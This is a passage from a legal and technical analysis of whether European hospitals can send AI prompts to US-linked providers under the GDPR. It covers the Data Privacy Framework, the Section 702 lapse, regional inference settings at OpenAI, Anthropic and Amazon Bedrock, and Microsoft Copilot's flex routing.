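The Commission's win is limited because the General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023 and did not decide whether later events had undermined the framework. It left the Commission to amend or suspend the decision if American law changed. In January 2025 President Trump had dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the agency meant to check how the complaint procedure works, which left it without a quorum. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld his dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the promises companies make under the framework. In *US Supreme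 Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, counted 259 mentions of the FTC in the Commission's decision and called on the Commission to withdraw it.

The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports the Commission's view that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access. That is correct for the FTC. But noyb also argues that the review court is part of the Justice Department and that its independence rests on an order the president can change at any time. *Slaughter* concerned limits that Congress had placed on the president, so it does not remove a limit the executive has placed on itself, although no statute stops the executive from removing that limit.

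Latombe has appealed to the CJEU (case C-703/25 P), which had not ruled by mid-November 2026. Schrems has said his lawyers are drafting a separate challenge, but he had not filed it by then. The framework therefore remains in force in December 2026, and a hospital may rely on it for a participating American company.

### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the expiry date set by Congress, but collection under it continues. Orders and directives already issued stay in effect until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection under that certification. A company that refuses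 a directive before then still risks contempt of court. Some lawmakers feared that providers would go to court over the lapse and stop cooperating in the meantime, but McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

Leading members of both parties want to restore Section 702 before the new Congress takes office. One plan is to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Whether to do so was undecided as of 18 November, and Congress had not renewed the law by early December.

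The debate in Washington is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. That rule would protect only US persons, so it wouldn't help a patient in Munich. Whether Congress renews the law matters more to Europeans. If it doesn't, from March 2027 the government would generally have to obtain an individual order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A surgeon in Munich would rarely meet that description, but a defence ministry would, because the definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments.

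### Why ordinary inference fits the EDPB's cloud case

After Schrems II, companies needed to know which extra safeguards could make a transfer under standard contractual clauses lawful. *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (EDPB, 2021) considers seven use cases and accepts technical measures in five of them, each under strict conditions, but few of those measures suit a hospital that wants a model to summarise a letter.

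| Measure the EDPB accepts | Main condition | Use for the discharge letter |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption before storage abroad | Only the exporter, or a body it trusts in a protected country, holds the keys | Works for a backup, but the model cannot summarise text it cannot read |
| Pseudonymisation | Authorities cannot identify the patient even by combining the text with other data they hold | Possible for a routine fracture, doubtful for a rare disease |
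| Encryption in transit | Protocols that resist the foreign state's own attacks | Necessary, but the provider decrypts the letter on arrival |
| A specially protected recipient | Foreign law exempts the recipient from access, for instance because of medical secrecy | Might cover a hospital in Boston, but not a general cloud company |
| Splitting data between processors in different countries | No processor can reconstruct the data, and the governments do not cooperate | Ordinary model services send the whole prompt to one host |

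Pseudonymisation is the most practical of these. The hospital could replace the name and date of birth with codes and restore them in the finished summary. But the EDPB warns that authorities may already hold records of who used an online service and when, which could help them identify the patient.

Use Case 6 covers a transfer to a cloud provider that must read the data to do its job. The EDPB declared itself "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" to prevent excessive access there. Ordinary inference meets its conditions one by one:

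1. The hospital sends a letter to an outside processor, the model host, in a third country. The same holds if the host's staff there open the letter remotely.
2. The host needs plaintext, because ordinary GPUs calculate on unencrypted values.
3. The host has the keys. It ends the encrypted connection on its own server and can unlock what it stores. The EDPB notes that a duty under Section 702 may extend to handing over keys, so encryption in transit and on disk does not solve the problem even in combination.
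4. The authorities' powers over the host exceed what is necessary and proportionate, and the host is subject to them in practice.

The last condition depends on the law, which has changed since the EDPB wrote its recommendations. In 2020 the CJEU found US surveillance powers excessive. In 2023 the Commission found that Executive Order 14086 had fixed this. The EDPB has said that the order's safeguards apply to every transfer to the United States, whichever legal tool the exporter uses. So Use Case 6 does not currently prevent a Munich hospital from using a model in Virginia.

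The EDPB's conclusion would matter again if the CJEU annulled the framework because of surveillance. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, stressed in November 2026 that *Slaughter* does not affect standard contractual clauses or the other transfer tools. But an exporter who switches to the clauses must assess the same surveillance law and would have to explain why the EDPB's conclusion did not apply. The recommendations still allow the exporter to show that the problematic law is not applied in practice to its kind of data or importer. A hospital could try this for discharge letters, though secret directives make the claim hard to prove. The EDPB also did not rule out future technology that needs no readable data, and hardware that hides plaintext from its operator is an attempt at that.

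### A US-owned provider with servers in Frankfurt

Many European customers choose an EU region to avoid these questions. Suppose the hospital signs with the Irish subsidiary of an American company, the model runs in Frankfurt, and only staff in the EEA can open prompts. Under the EDPB's test, that is not a transfer, but it becomes one if an engineer in Seattle opens the letter to fix a fault. The EDPB covers this kind of remote access within a corporate group in Use Case 7, and again finds no effective technical safeguard if the foreign law is excessive. The position is less clear if the hospital contracts directly with the American company, because the recipient is then arguably in the United States even though its machine is in Frankfurt.

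German authorities have disagreed about whether an American parent's power over its European subsidiary is enough to make hosting data with that subsidiary an unlawful transfer. In 2022 two municipal hospital companies sought software for managing patients' discharge. One bidder planned to host it with the Luxembourg subsidiary of an American group, on servers in Germany. In July the procurement chamber of Baden-Württemberg excluded the bid because it considered the latent risk of access by American authorities to be an unlawful transfer. In September the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe reversed this decision. It held that the hospitals could rely on the bidder's binding promise to process the data only in Germany, and did not have to assume that a subsidiary would follow unlawful instructions from its parent.

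The conference of German data protection authorities took a middle position in January 2023. It said the risk that a parent will order a subsidiary to send data abroad is not in itself a transfer, but can make the subsidiary an unreliable processor. This view fits the EDPB's approach and is more persuasive than the procurement chamber's position. A transfer requires someone to disclose data or make them available. Until that happens there is only a risk, which other provisions of the GDPR address.

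The main GDPR provision is Article 28, which requires a hospital to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The processor must also follow the hospital's documented instructions. Only EU or member state law can override those instructions, so a subsidiary that forwards a hospital's letter to comply with a US directive breaches the GDPR, even if its parent would face contempt proceedings for refusing. For transfers, the European Data Protection Board suggests requiring the importer to list the foreign laws that apply to it, report past requests and state what it may not disclose. A careful hospital would ask an Irish subsidiary for the same information. The answers would help little with intelligence orders, which the company may have to keep secret, and a contract cannot bind the US government.

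Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. The EDPB stresses that controllers may need the measures in its recommendations even for data processed within the EEA. For the discharge letter, that could mean removing identifiers before processing, switching off monitoring that stores data, and contractually excluding remote access from the United States. Article 32 does not require the hospital to eliminate every risk, so the hospital could argue that American agencies have little interest in records of hip replacements.

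Article 48 adds little, because it does not apply to an order that the American government serves on the parent at home.

For the hospital, hosting in the EU mainly removes its dependence on the Data Privacy Framework. If the CJEU annulled the framework, inference in Frankfurt could lawfully continue, while support from Seattle would need a new legal basis. That is an advantage under European law for an organisation that cannot quickly rebuild its software, but it gives American agencies no reason to stop seeking the data.

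### Which people and companies Section 702 covers

The statute defines a target by nationality and whereabouts. Liu (2023) explains in *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* that the protections in this part of FISA depend mainly on the target's nationality, not on where the collection takes place. A German doctor in Munich, for example, is a permissible target whether her prompts go to Virginia or Frankfurt.

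The location of data might still matter at the stage of collection. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as collection from communications systems inside the United States, which was its original purpose, and some lawyers infer that it does not reach a server in Frankfurt. But the statute contains no such exception for a company under American jurisdiction, and the EDPB considers that the duty to hand over data covers whatever an American importer has in its possession, custody or control. Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor, advised the German data protection authorities in 2021 that data held in Europe could fall under Section 702. No public court decision settles the point, so a customer cannot be sure that data in Frankfurt is out of reach.

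The rules on targets are narrower than many critics imply. Since 2024, foreign intelligence has included information on the international cocaine trade, so an agency could target the cocaine courier from the previous section, whose letter the hospital summarised, without showing probable cause to a judge. But the same 2024 law permanently banned collecting messages that merely mention a target. The hospital's prompt is neither to nor from the courier, so to obtain it under Section 702 the agency would have to target the hospital's own account and expect foreign intelligence from it. It would be odd to do that for one courier, but a defence ministry's account would be an obvious target.

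Once an account is a target, a directive can require the provider to help with the collection. That could include copying prompts as they arrive, which zero data retention would not prevent.

The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, also expanded the range of companies that must assist with Section 702 surveillance. Section 702 had covered telecoms carriers, communication and remote computing services, and other communication providers with access to messages. Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. The change followed secret litigation in which the surveillance courts ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, was not a provider under the earlier definition.

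The change probably makes little difference to model hosts, which already fit the older categories. It matters for the firms that support them, such as data centre landlords, companies that rent out GPU servers and contractors that repair the servers. A German provider that runs an open model on its own software could still rely on an American firm in one of these roles, and access to the machines might be enough to make that firm subject to US surveillance law.

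Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, called the range of companies "dizzying". The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new clause only for the type of provider in the litigation, but that promise does not bind later administrations. A bill in the current Congress would narrow the definition again. Outsiders cannot tell how often the government has used the clause.

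### Whether prompts are safer in the United States

Some defenders of American clouds argue that Europeans lose protection by moving data out of the United States. A US agency collecting data inside the country must act under FISA, with oversight from its court, but abroad it can act under Executive Order 12333 without a judge. On this view, a hospital that moves its prompts from Virginia to Frankfurt loses the court's oversight.

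The legal premise is largely right, and one detail of Executive Order 14086 strengthens it. The order's requirements of necessity and proportionality apply to American signals intelligence everywhere, but the complaint procedure that the Commission negotiated for Europeans covers only data transferred to the United States from a qualifying country. If the NSA broke into a server in Frankfurt and copied a prompt that had never left Germany, the patient could not use the Data Protection Review Court, which would be open to them if the hospital had sent the letter to Virginia.

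Executive Order 12333 doesn't let US agencies compel companies to hand over data. An agency that taps a cable to Frankfurt gets encrypted traffic, and to read the prompts it must attack the encryption or the machines. Under a Section 702 directive, the provider itself delivers readable text. If a service encrypts its connections and secures its servers, compelling the provider is the easier way for an agency to get the prompts.

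The effect of moving inference to the EU depends on who operates the server. With an American provider, moving to Frankfurt probably leaves the Section 702 risk in place and adds exposure to overseas collection, so there is a good case against the move if surveillance is the only concern. With a European provider that has no American parent, staff or critical suppliers, the US government has no direct way to compel the provider to hand over prompts, and an agency would have to break in. The main defence is then the provider's security, which may be weaker at a small host than at Microsoft.

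If Section 702 ends in March 2027 without a replacement, collection from an American server would generally need an individual order, while the rules for collection abroad would stay the same. In June 2026, Senators Cotton and Grassley, both Republican committee chairmen, asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could lead agencies to collect more of it overseas, including from servers in Europe.

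## Regional inference settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon

Running inference on an American-owned server in Frankfurt may do little to protect prompts from American intelligence agencies, but it can help a European customer avoid an international data transfer under the GDPR, and some contracts require European processing. Whether a provider's regional setting meets these needs depends on its exact terms. In November 2026, OpenAI ran models in Europe for customers it had approved, Anthropic offered no European inference on its own service, and Amazon let customers choose whether inference ran in a single region, within the EU or worldwide.

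### OpenAI's ten regions

OpenAI lets eligible customers assign a project on its API, the interface through which software sends prompts, to one of ten regions. If a feature needs to save content, OpenAI stores it in the chosen region. But it runs the model locally in only three regions: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. For the other seven (Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom), OpenAI may process prompts in another country and keep them there temporarily.

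OpenAI's "Europe" covers the EEA and Switzerland, so a machine near Zurich could summarise the Munich discharge letter. The GDPR allows this because Switzerland has an adequacy decision, but a hospital that had promised its patients EU-only processing would break that promise.

The software picks the region through the address it calls, and an address that starts with "eu" leads to European machines. Cloudflare decrypts traffic inside the region only for the European and American addresses, and OpenAI makes no such commitment for the Emirati one. A project without a fixed region can use the European address for single requests, but if the programmer forgets the prefix, the request still succeeds and gets ordinary global processing.

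The regional promise covers customer content, meaning prompts, files and outputs. It does not cover what OpenAI calls system data: account details, usage statistics, billing information, support requests and the schema for structured outputs. The schema is a template that tells the model which fields to fill in. Field names such as "diagnosis" and "medication" reveal nothing about a particular patient, but a schema that lists real patient names as permitted values could carry those names out of Europe. An employee who pastes a letter into a support request to show what went wrong could also send its contents out of Europe. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool operator's own terms apply.

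European processing costs 10% more for models released since 5 March 2026, and it offers fewer models and speeds. GPT-6 Astra runs in Europe at standard speed but not in its faster modes. The Emirates region offers three models, none from the GPT-6 generation, and requires extra approval.

ChatGPT has separate settings for business and university customers. Under these settings, OpenAI guarantees only that the GPU work on customer content stays in the region. Authentication, routing, analytics, coordination between services and text extraction from uploaded files may happen anywhere. A doctor who pastes the letter into the chat window avoids the extraction step, but the guarantee still doesn't cover the machines that route her text to the GPU. OpenAI is developing a broader option.

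### Reduced retention as a condition for Europe

An American customer can choose the US region and keep OpenAI's normal terms, including the abuse-monitoring logs. For every other region, OpenAI requires the customer to get approval for stricter limits on those logs and sign an amendment on retention.

For Europe, OpenAI accepts four arrangements. Zero data retention and modified abuse monitoring both keep prompts out of the logs, except for images that may show child abuse. The other two apply to certain models and let OpenAI keep some content even when a customer uses a European region. One keeps it encrypted and closed to human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. The other keeps it only where OpenAI's classifiers flag a possible violation.

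This condition makes it hard to judge the effect of the region itself. If the Munich hospital moves from a default project to a European one and signs up for zero retention, it becomes much less exposed to an American warrant, but nearly all of that gain comes from no longer having a stored copy. A hospital in Boston could get the same benefit by applying for zero retention and staying in the US region.

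The condition also excludes some customers. OpenAI decides who qualifies, and a customer with reduced monitoring is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. A university hospital can probably do that, but a village practice may not get to speak to OpenAI's sales team.

### Anthropic's choice between "us" and "global"

On Anthropic's own API, the `inference_geo` parameter controls where the model runs for each request. It can be set to "global" or "us". With "global", the default, inference may run in any geography where Anthropic has capacity. With "us", it runs only on US infrastructure, at 1.1 times the standard price for all categories of tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. The parameter works with Claude 4.6 and later models, and requests to older models fail if they include it.

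An administrator can list the permitted values for a workspace, Anthropic's equivalent of a project, and set a default. The API returns an error if a request specifies any other value. This is a useful safeguard for an American bank, because a careless programmer can't override it.

A second setting determines where Anthropic stores data, converts images and executes code. So far, the only option has been the United States. Zero retention would remove most stored copies, but it wouldn't move the computation to Europe.

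Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* describes a single switch for business users of the Claude apps. The switch covers every Claude app and background jobs such as naming conversations. With it on, usage again costs 1.1 times the usual rate. It does not affect storage or connected services such as Slack and Google Drive.

The United States is therefore the only location that a German customer can guarantee on these services. A hospital that insisted on using Anthropic directly might still find "us" easier to defend than "global", because it would have to assess one foreign legal system instead of an open-ended list of them. If Anthropic has joined the Data Privacy Framework, the hospital would not need to make even that one assessment.

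European customers who want Claude to run in Europe have to go through a cloud company. Anthropic lists European availability on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex, with Microsoft's Foundry to follow. It also tells customers that they can choose country-specific deployment in Europe. Amazon offers this in a few countries, but not in Germany for Anthropic's Opus models.

Regional terms for customers who buy through Amazon depend on the product. Claude Platform on AWS uses Anthropic's `inference_geo` pricing, while Bedrock, which Amazon operates, has its own regional system.

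### Single-region, geographic and global inference on Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its data centres into regions, such as Frankfurt or Ireland. A customer's software sends its request to one of them, the source region. An inference profile then determines which destination regions may process it. AWS offers three degrees of freedom:

- With single-region inference, the source region does the work itself.
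- With a geographic profile, any region on a fixed list within, for example, the EU may do it.
- With a global profile, any supported commercial region in the world may do it, at a price about 10% below the geographic one.

The list of destination regions in an AWS geographic profile never changes, and AWS puts new regions in new profiles. Global profiles grow as AWS adds regions. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* also warns that a request can reach regions the customer has not enabled in its account.

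A customer's options depend on the model and the source region. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists them for a model released in July 2026. Calls from Frankfurt have no single-region option. The EU profile may send the hospital's letter to Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland or Paris, and the global profile may send it anywhere. In Europe, only Ireland and Stockholm offer single-region inference, and only through Mantle, the newer of Bedrock's two access points. Calls from London or Zurich add those cities to the EU profile's list, so a hospital group whose software runs in a Zurich data centre could have its prompts processed outside the EU even though the profile is named "eu".

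Stored data mostly stay in the source region. However, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps some or all prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and for most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, and stores them wherever the request ran. If the hospital used Fable 5 from Frankfurt, a copy of the letter could end up in Spain. The rule does not cover Claude Opus 5. An earlier AWS post, *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*, assured customers that prompts exist only in memory at the destination, but that is no longer true for every model.

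The retention setting also applies only in the region where it is chosen, according to AWS's *Data retention*, so a hospital that switched its software from Frankfurt to Ireland would have to set it again.

### Account rules and the London case

Any programmer can name a profile in the code, so larger organisations enforce their choice through account rules. AWS offers identity policies, which determine what a particular user or program may do, and service control policies, which set limits for all of an organisation's accounts.

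Rules written for older cloud services, such as a ban on Virginia, Ohio and other named regions to keep data in Europe, can fail to stop global requests. AWS checks a global request partly against a version of the model that belongs to no region, and records the region in that check as "unspecified", so a ban on named regions never matches it. A rule that refuses everything outside an approved list does stop global requests, as long as "unspecified" is not on the list. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* supplies a rule that blocks them explicitly.

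If the administrator approves only Frankfurt, requests through the EU profile fail even when Frankfurt has capacity, because the rules must allow every destination on the profile's list. The hospital therefore cannot use the EU profile while blocking Spain, and AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* tells customers to allow all the listed destinations.

AWS architect Zaid Barkat described a stricter case in a 2026 post, reprinted by the University of Hong Kong's continuing-education school (HKU SPACE) as *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock*. A global organisation with American headquarters wanted its engineers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but its compliance team insisted that all processing take place in London.

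Barkat's team first tried Mantle, which had only EU and global routes from London. The EU route could have sent the engineers' code to Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris. The older access point ran two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, entirely in London, but it accepted calls to them only through an inference profile, and all the ready-made profiles routed requests across regions. So the team created its own "application inference profiles", each pointing only to the London copy of one model. An identity policy then allowed calls only to those profiles and models, and only in London.

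Setup took a few minutes, but the engineers had to give up newer models because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 ran only across regions on that access point. Barkat recommends this approach only when a rule names a specific region, and suggests the EU profile for anyone who just needs processing somewhere in the EU.

He also gives auditors three checks using CloudTrail, the AWS log of activity in a customer's account. Every model call should show London as its region, the same search in every other region should find nothing, and each refused call should trace back to a deliberate test. But a call that went from London to Frankfurt would pass all three, because CloudTrail records a cross-region request in its source region. The policy's list of permitted profiles keeps the prompts in London, so an auditor should read that list first.

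### The discharge letter on each route

The main terms compare as follows, with Claude Opus 5 as the example for Bedrock.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a customer can fix inference | US, Europe with Switzerland, or UAE | US only | One region, a geography such as the EU, or no limit |
| Where stored content sits | The chosen region, out of ten | US | Mostly the source region |
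| Price of a limit | 10% more for recent models | 10% more | Global inference is about 10% cheaper than geographic |
| Condition for Europe | Approval and a retention amendment | Not available | A one-time form for first use of Claude |
| Evidence of location | The address and project settings | A field in each reply | A log in the customer's account |

All three companies charge about 10% more to limit where inference runs. A hospital that summarises short letters will rarely base its choice on this surcharge.

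The Munich letter could take any of these routes:

| Route | Where the model may run | What may leave the EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, European address | EEA or Switzerland | The letter, but only to Switzerland; usage data and the output schema, to any country |
| ChatGPT with European inference, letter uploaded as a Word file | EEA or Switzerland | The whole letter, during text extraction |
| Anthropic API, "global" | Anywhere | The whole letter; stored copies sit in the US |
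| Anthropic API, "us" | US | The whole letter |
| Bedrock from Frankfurt, EU profile | Six regions in the EU | No part of the letter |
| Bedrock from Frankfurt, global profile | Any supported commercial region | The whole letter |
| Bedrock from Ireland, single region | Ireland | No part of the letter |

Bedrock's EU profile gives the hospital the tightest limit with the least paperwork, but it can't restrict the letter to Germany. Amazon announced a product that can, AWS AI Factories, on 2 December. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), customers in regulated industries can now use it to run Claude inside their own data centres. A single hospital is unlikely to buy an AI Factory, though a state health network might.

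The table covers only location. Amazon is an American company whichever Bedrock route a customer uses, and the legal powers over it described in the section on the Microsoft case extend to Ireland.

Cornelißen's *EU-Region für Claude* (2026) notes that the German tax code requires businesses to keep their books in Germany, or electronically in another EU state if the tax office retains full access. Keeping them outside the EU requires the tax office's permission, which it can withdraw. A business that fails to report where its bookkeeping system is located risks a fine of €2,500 to €250,000. If the hospital used a model to process invoices and left the resulting records on the provider's servers, it would need that permission for Anthropic's American storage but not for an EU region on Bedrock. The rule does not apply to invoice processing that leaves no records with the provider.

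Cornelißen also calls the region the wrong lever for data protection, which is right for American warrants but slightly overstated for the GDPR's transfer rules.

### Checking where a prompt ran

Amazon gives the most detailed evidence. AWS CloudTrail logs each cross-region request and records the region that processed it in a field called `inferenceRegion`. One published log entry shows a call made in Zurich on 7 October 2025 that ran in Spain. The hospital could search its log every night and raise an alarm if any value is outside the EU.

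AWS treats model calls through Mantle as "data events", which it does not log by default and charges extra to record. This affects the strictest location setting, because Mantle is the only single-region route for Claude Opus 5 in Europe. A hospital that chose Ireland to be certain where its prompts were processed would have no CloudTrail record of them until someone switched the logging on.

Anthropic returns an `inference_geo` field with each answer, showing where inference ran. The hospital can store this value with the summary and reject any answer with the wrong one, but by then the prompt has already been processed in the wrong place. Anthropic's documentation shows the field only for a US request.

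OpenAI provides less evidence of where a single prompt ran. On the API, the customer can confirm which address its software called and which region its project is set to. In ChatGPT, an administrator can see the workspace's data region and, if shown, its inference region. These are OpenAI's configured values and don't show where an individual conversation was processed.

A customer can learn little more by testing from outside. The address of the server that answers shows at most where the encrypted connection ends, which may be far from the GPU. Response times don't help either, because network delays are small compared with the seconds a model typically takes to answer. AWS measured delays of 7 milliseconds between Zurich and Frankfurt and 29 milliseconds between Zurich and Spain. Even a transatlantic round trip, at roughly a tenth of a second, would be indistinguishable from the normal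 variation of a busy service.

So the log, the reply field and the settings page all come from the company the customer wants to check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but Ansari finds that this readiness assumes cooperation from the deployer, the organisation that runs the model. None is adequate when the deployer is a highly capable state. The survey covers regulation in general, not data residency, but a location report also depends on the deployer's cooperation.

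The reports still have some value, because a provider that lied about location would be breaking its contract with thousands of customers, and many of its own engineers would know. The GDPR also requires a processor to allow audits, so the hospital, or more realistically an outside auditor acting for many customers, can examine the routing system itself. However, a software update can change the system after the audit.

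The more likely failure is a customer mistake, such as leaving out a prefix or copying sample code that calls a global profile, as AWS's sample code for Claude Opus 5 does. Customers can catch these mistakes without trusting anyone else by reviewing their own code and blocking every route they don't want.

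## Microsoft Copilot and the EU Data Boundary

Customers who use the OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon APIs choose in their code where a prompt goes. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, Microsoft chooses, within limits that the customer's administrator can set. Doctors at the Munich hospital who use Copilot cannot choose a region themselves, so they depend on the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's promise to keep European customers' data in Europe. In 2026, Microsoft changed several times how far that promise covers AI.

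### The commitment and its exceptions

Microsoft built the boundary in stages, starting in January 2023 with customer data, such as files and emails. A year later Microsoft (2024) added pseudonymised personal data, which its systems write into logs automatically. In February 2025 it added the logs and case notes that customers exchange with its support staff. The boundary covers the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA): Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

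The promise is contractual. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, writes that it goes beyond what regulation requires and that eligible customers get it in their contracts without paying extra (Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*). He is right about the GDPR, which allows transfers abroad under the conditions in its Chapter V. ITdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* wrongly says that the GDPR obliges Microsoft to keep the data in Europe. If Microsoft sent a prompt to Virginia on a valid legal basis, the hospital might have a contract claim, but a regulator would not necessarily have a case.

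Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* and related pages list standing exceptions:

- Staff outside the boundary may remotely open data stored inside it, which can count as a transfer under the EDPB's test.
- Some services export data by design. Azure Databricks, a data analysis service, stores its users' names and email addresses in the United States.
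- Customers can cause a transfer themselves, for instance by choosing the "Global" deployment of a model on Azure.
- In rare security incidents that need a worldwide investigation, customer data may leave, according to TechRepublic's *Landmark EU Data Boundary for Microsoft Cloud is Complete*.

Microsoft also publishes a dated log of changes to these pages. Many entries record the end of an exception. For example, Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, stopped exporting some pseudonymised data in September 2024. Two entries from 2026 record additions instead. On 7 January Microsoft added Anthropic's models to the exceptions that apply to every service, and on 3 April it added Copilot to the services that regularly send some data out of the boundary.

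Microsoft also offers to process Copilot prompts within a single country, with Germany among the countries scheduled for 2026. It limits this commitment to "normal operations" and to models hosted on its Azure OpenAI service.

### Flex routing

The April entry concerned flex routing, a setting that lets Microsoft run Copilot's inference in the United States, Canada or Australia when European data centres run short of GPUs at busy times.

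Copilot can send more than the typed question outside the EU Data Boundary. Before the model runs, Copilot searches the user's mail and files for relevant text and attaches it to the request. If a doctor asks Copilot to draft a discharge letter from the ward's correspondence, the request includes relevant emails. Microsoft stresses that it encrypts data in transit and at rest, and that stored data stay inside the boundary apart from "limited pseudonymized data" kept elsewhere for security and operations. Neither measure applies to the computation, which needs plaintext.

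Microsoft announced the change on Good Friday, 3 April 2026, and it took effect two weeks later. In the notice, reproduced in cloudscout.one's *MC1269223* (2026), Microsoft told administrators that flex routing was on by default for their tenant, meaning their organisation's account with Microsoft. Other customers received a different notice, MC1269219, under which it was off.

| Customer in the EU or EFTA | Default |
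|---|---|
| Tenant created after 25 March 2026 | On |
| Older tenant that received MC1269223 | On from 17 April 2026 |
| Older tenant that received MC1269219 | Off until an administrator allows it |
| Tenant with the "multi-geo" option, which spreads storage over several regions | No setting available |

Press reports differ on which customers had flex routing on by default. ITdaily, citing an interview that Microsoft gave to the Dutch technology site Tweakers, described a partial retreat from opt-out to opt-in. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* reported that Microsoft had switched flex routing on for everyone. The most plausible reading of the interview is in schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026), from a firm that advises on Microsoft licences. It says that large companies, schools, universities and public bodies might have flex routing off, depending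 on how Microsoft had classified them. A Munich university hospital therefore probably had it off, while a small private clinic probably did not. Microsoft's page still gives "on" as the default for eligible new tenants, so the retreat was incomplete.

An administrator can switch off flex routing in the Microsoft 365 admin center by going to Copilot > Settings > "Flexible inferencing during peak load periods" and choosing "Do not allow flex routing". This also switches it off for Copilot in Microsoft's business software and app-building tools, which have a second control in the Power Platform admin center. If the first control allows flex routing, the administrator needs to check the second separately, because Microsoft planned to turn the second on from 4 May, according to Topedia Blog's *Flex routing extends to Power Platform environments*.

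Microsoft sends some Copilot requests outside Europe at peak times because GPUs are scarce and European offices tend to be busy at the same hours. A request that cannot find a free machine in Europe would otherwise have to wait or fail. Microsoft says that peak periods are usually short, and customers who object can keep their inference in Europe. A firm that uses Copilot to edit marketing copy may well prefer a fast answer from Canada to a delayed one from Europe.

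These reasons justify offering the setting, but they are weaker grounds for turning it on without asking. *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?*, a post on the administrators' blog Office 365 for IT Pros, credits Microsoft with being open about the change. It objects to the default and the short notice because European customers had been able to assume that any feature affecting data location would start switched off. It warns that they must now "audit every change" their vendor makes. The post also questions whether Europe could run out of capacity when so few people use Copilot, but it gives no load figures. Proton, which sells competing office software, complained that Microsoft had moved the burden of compliance onto Microsoft's customers.

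No data protection authority seems to have commented publicly on flex routing. German authorities have accepted Microsoft 365 under conditions, according to the law firm Loschelder (2026). Microsoft reports that public bodies can use Copilot after a Dutch government reassessment in May 2026. Neither is an approval of inference abroad. The customer remains responsible under the GDPR, so if the clinic's administrator missed the notice over Easter, the clinic would have to explain the transfer.

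The clinic could probably justify a transfer to the United States under the Data Privacy Framework, as long as the framework remains in force. Canada has an adequacy decision for commercial organisations. Australia has none, so a transfer there would normally rest on standard contractual clauses and an assessment of Australian surveillance law. Few small clinics will have made such an assessment for a country where their prompts might be processed only when demand is high.

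### Pseudonymised data after EDPS v SRB

In pseudonymised data, a code replaces a person's name, and someone keeps the information that links the two. European lawyers long disagreed about whether such data count as personal for a recipient who has only the codes. If they do not, the GDPR's transfer rules would not protect them in that recipient's hands.

The EU Court of Justice addressed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. Some of the people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU institutions, that the board had never told them about Deloitte. The case fell under a separate regulation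 for EU bodies, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The Court held that:

1. Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person.
2. They normally remain personal for the body that can reverse the coding.
3. For a recipient they may cease to be personal, but only if the recipient cannot undo the coding or identify people by other reasonable means, such as combining the data with other sources.
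4. The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the body that collects them, at the time of collection. The board therefore could not rely on Deloitte's inability to identify anyone.

The ruling gives Microsoft little help with Copilot. Deloitte received codes from the board, a separate organisation that kept the key, whereas Microsoft runs both the logs and the user accounts their codes refer to. This puts Microsoft closer to the board's position. It could argue that the American company storing the logs cannot reach the accounts in Europe, but the standing exception for remote access would make that hard to prove. Microsoft also calls the material "pseudonymized personal data" in its own documents, so it does not treat it as anonymous.

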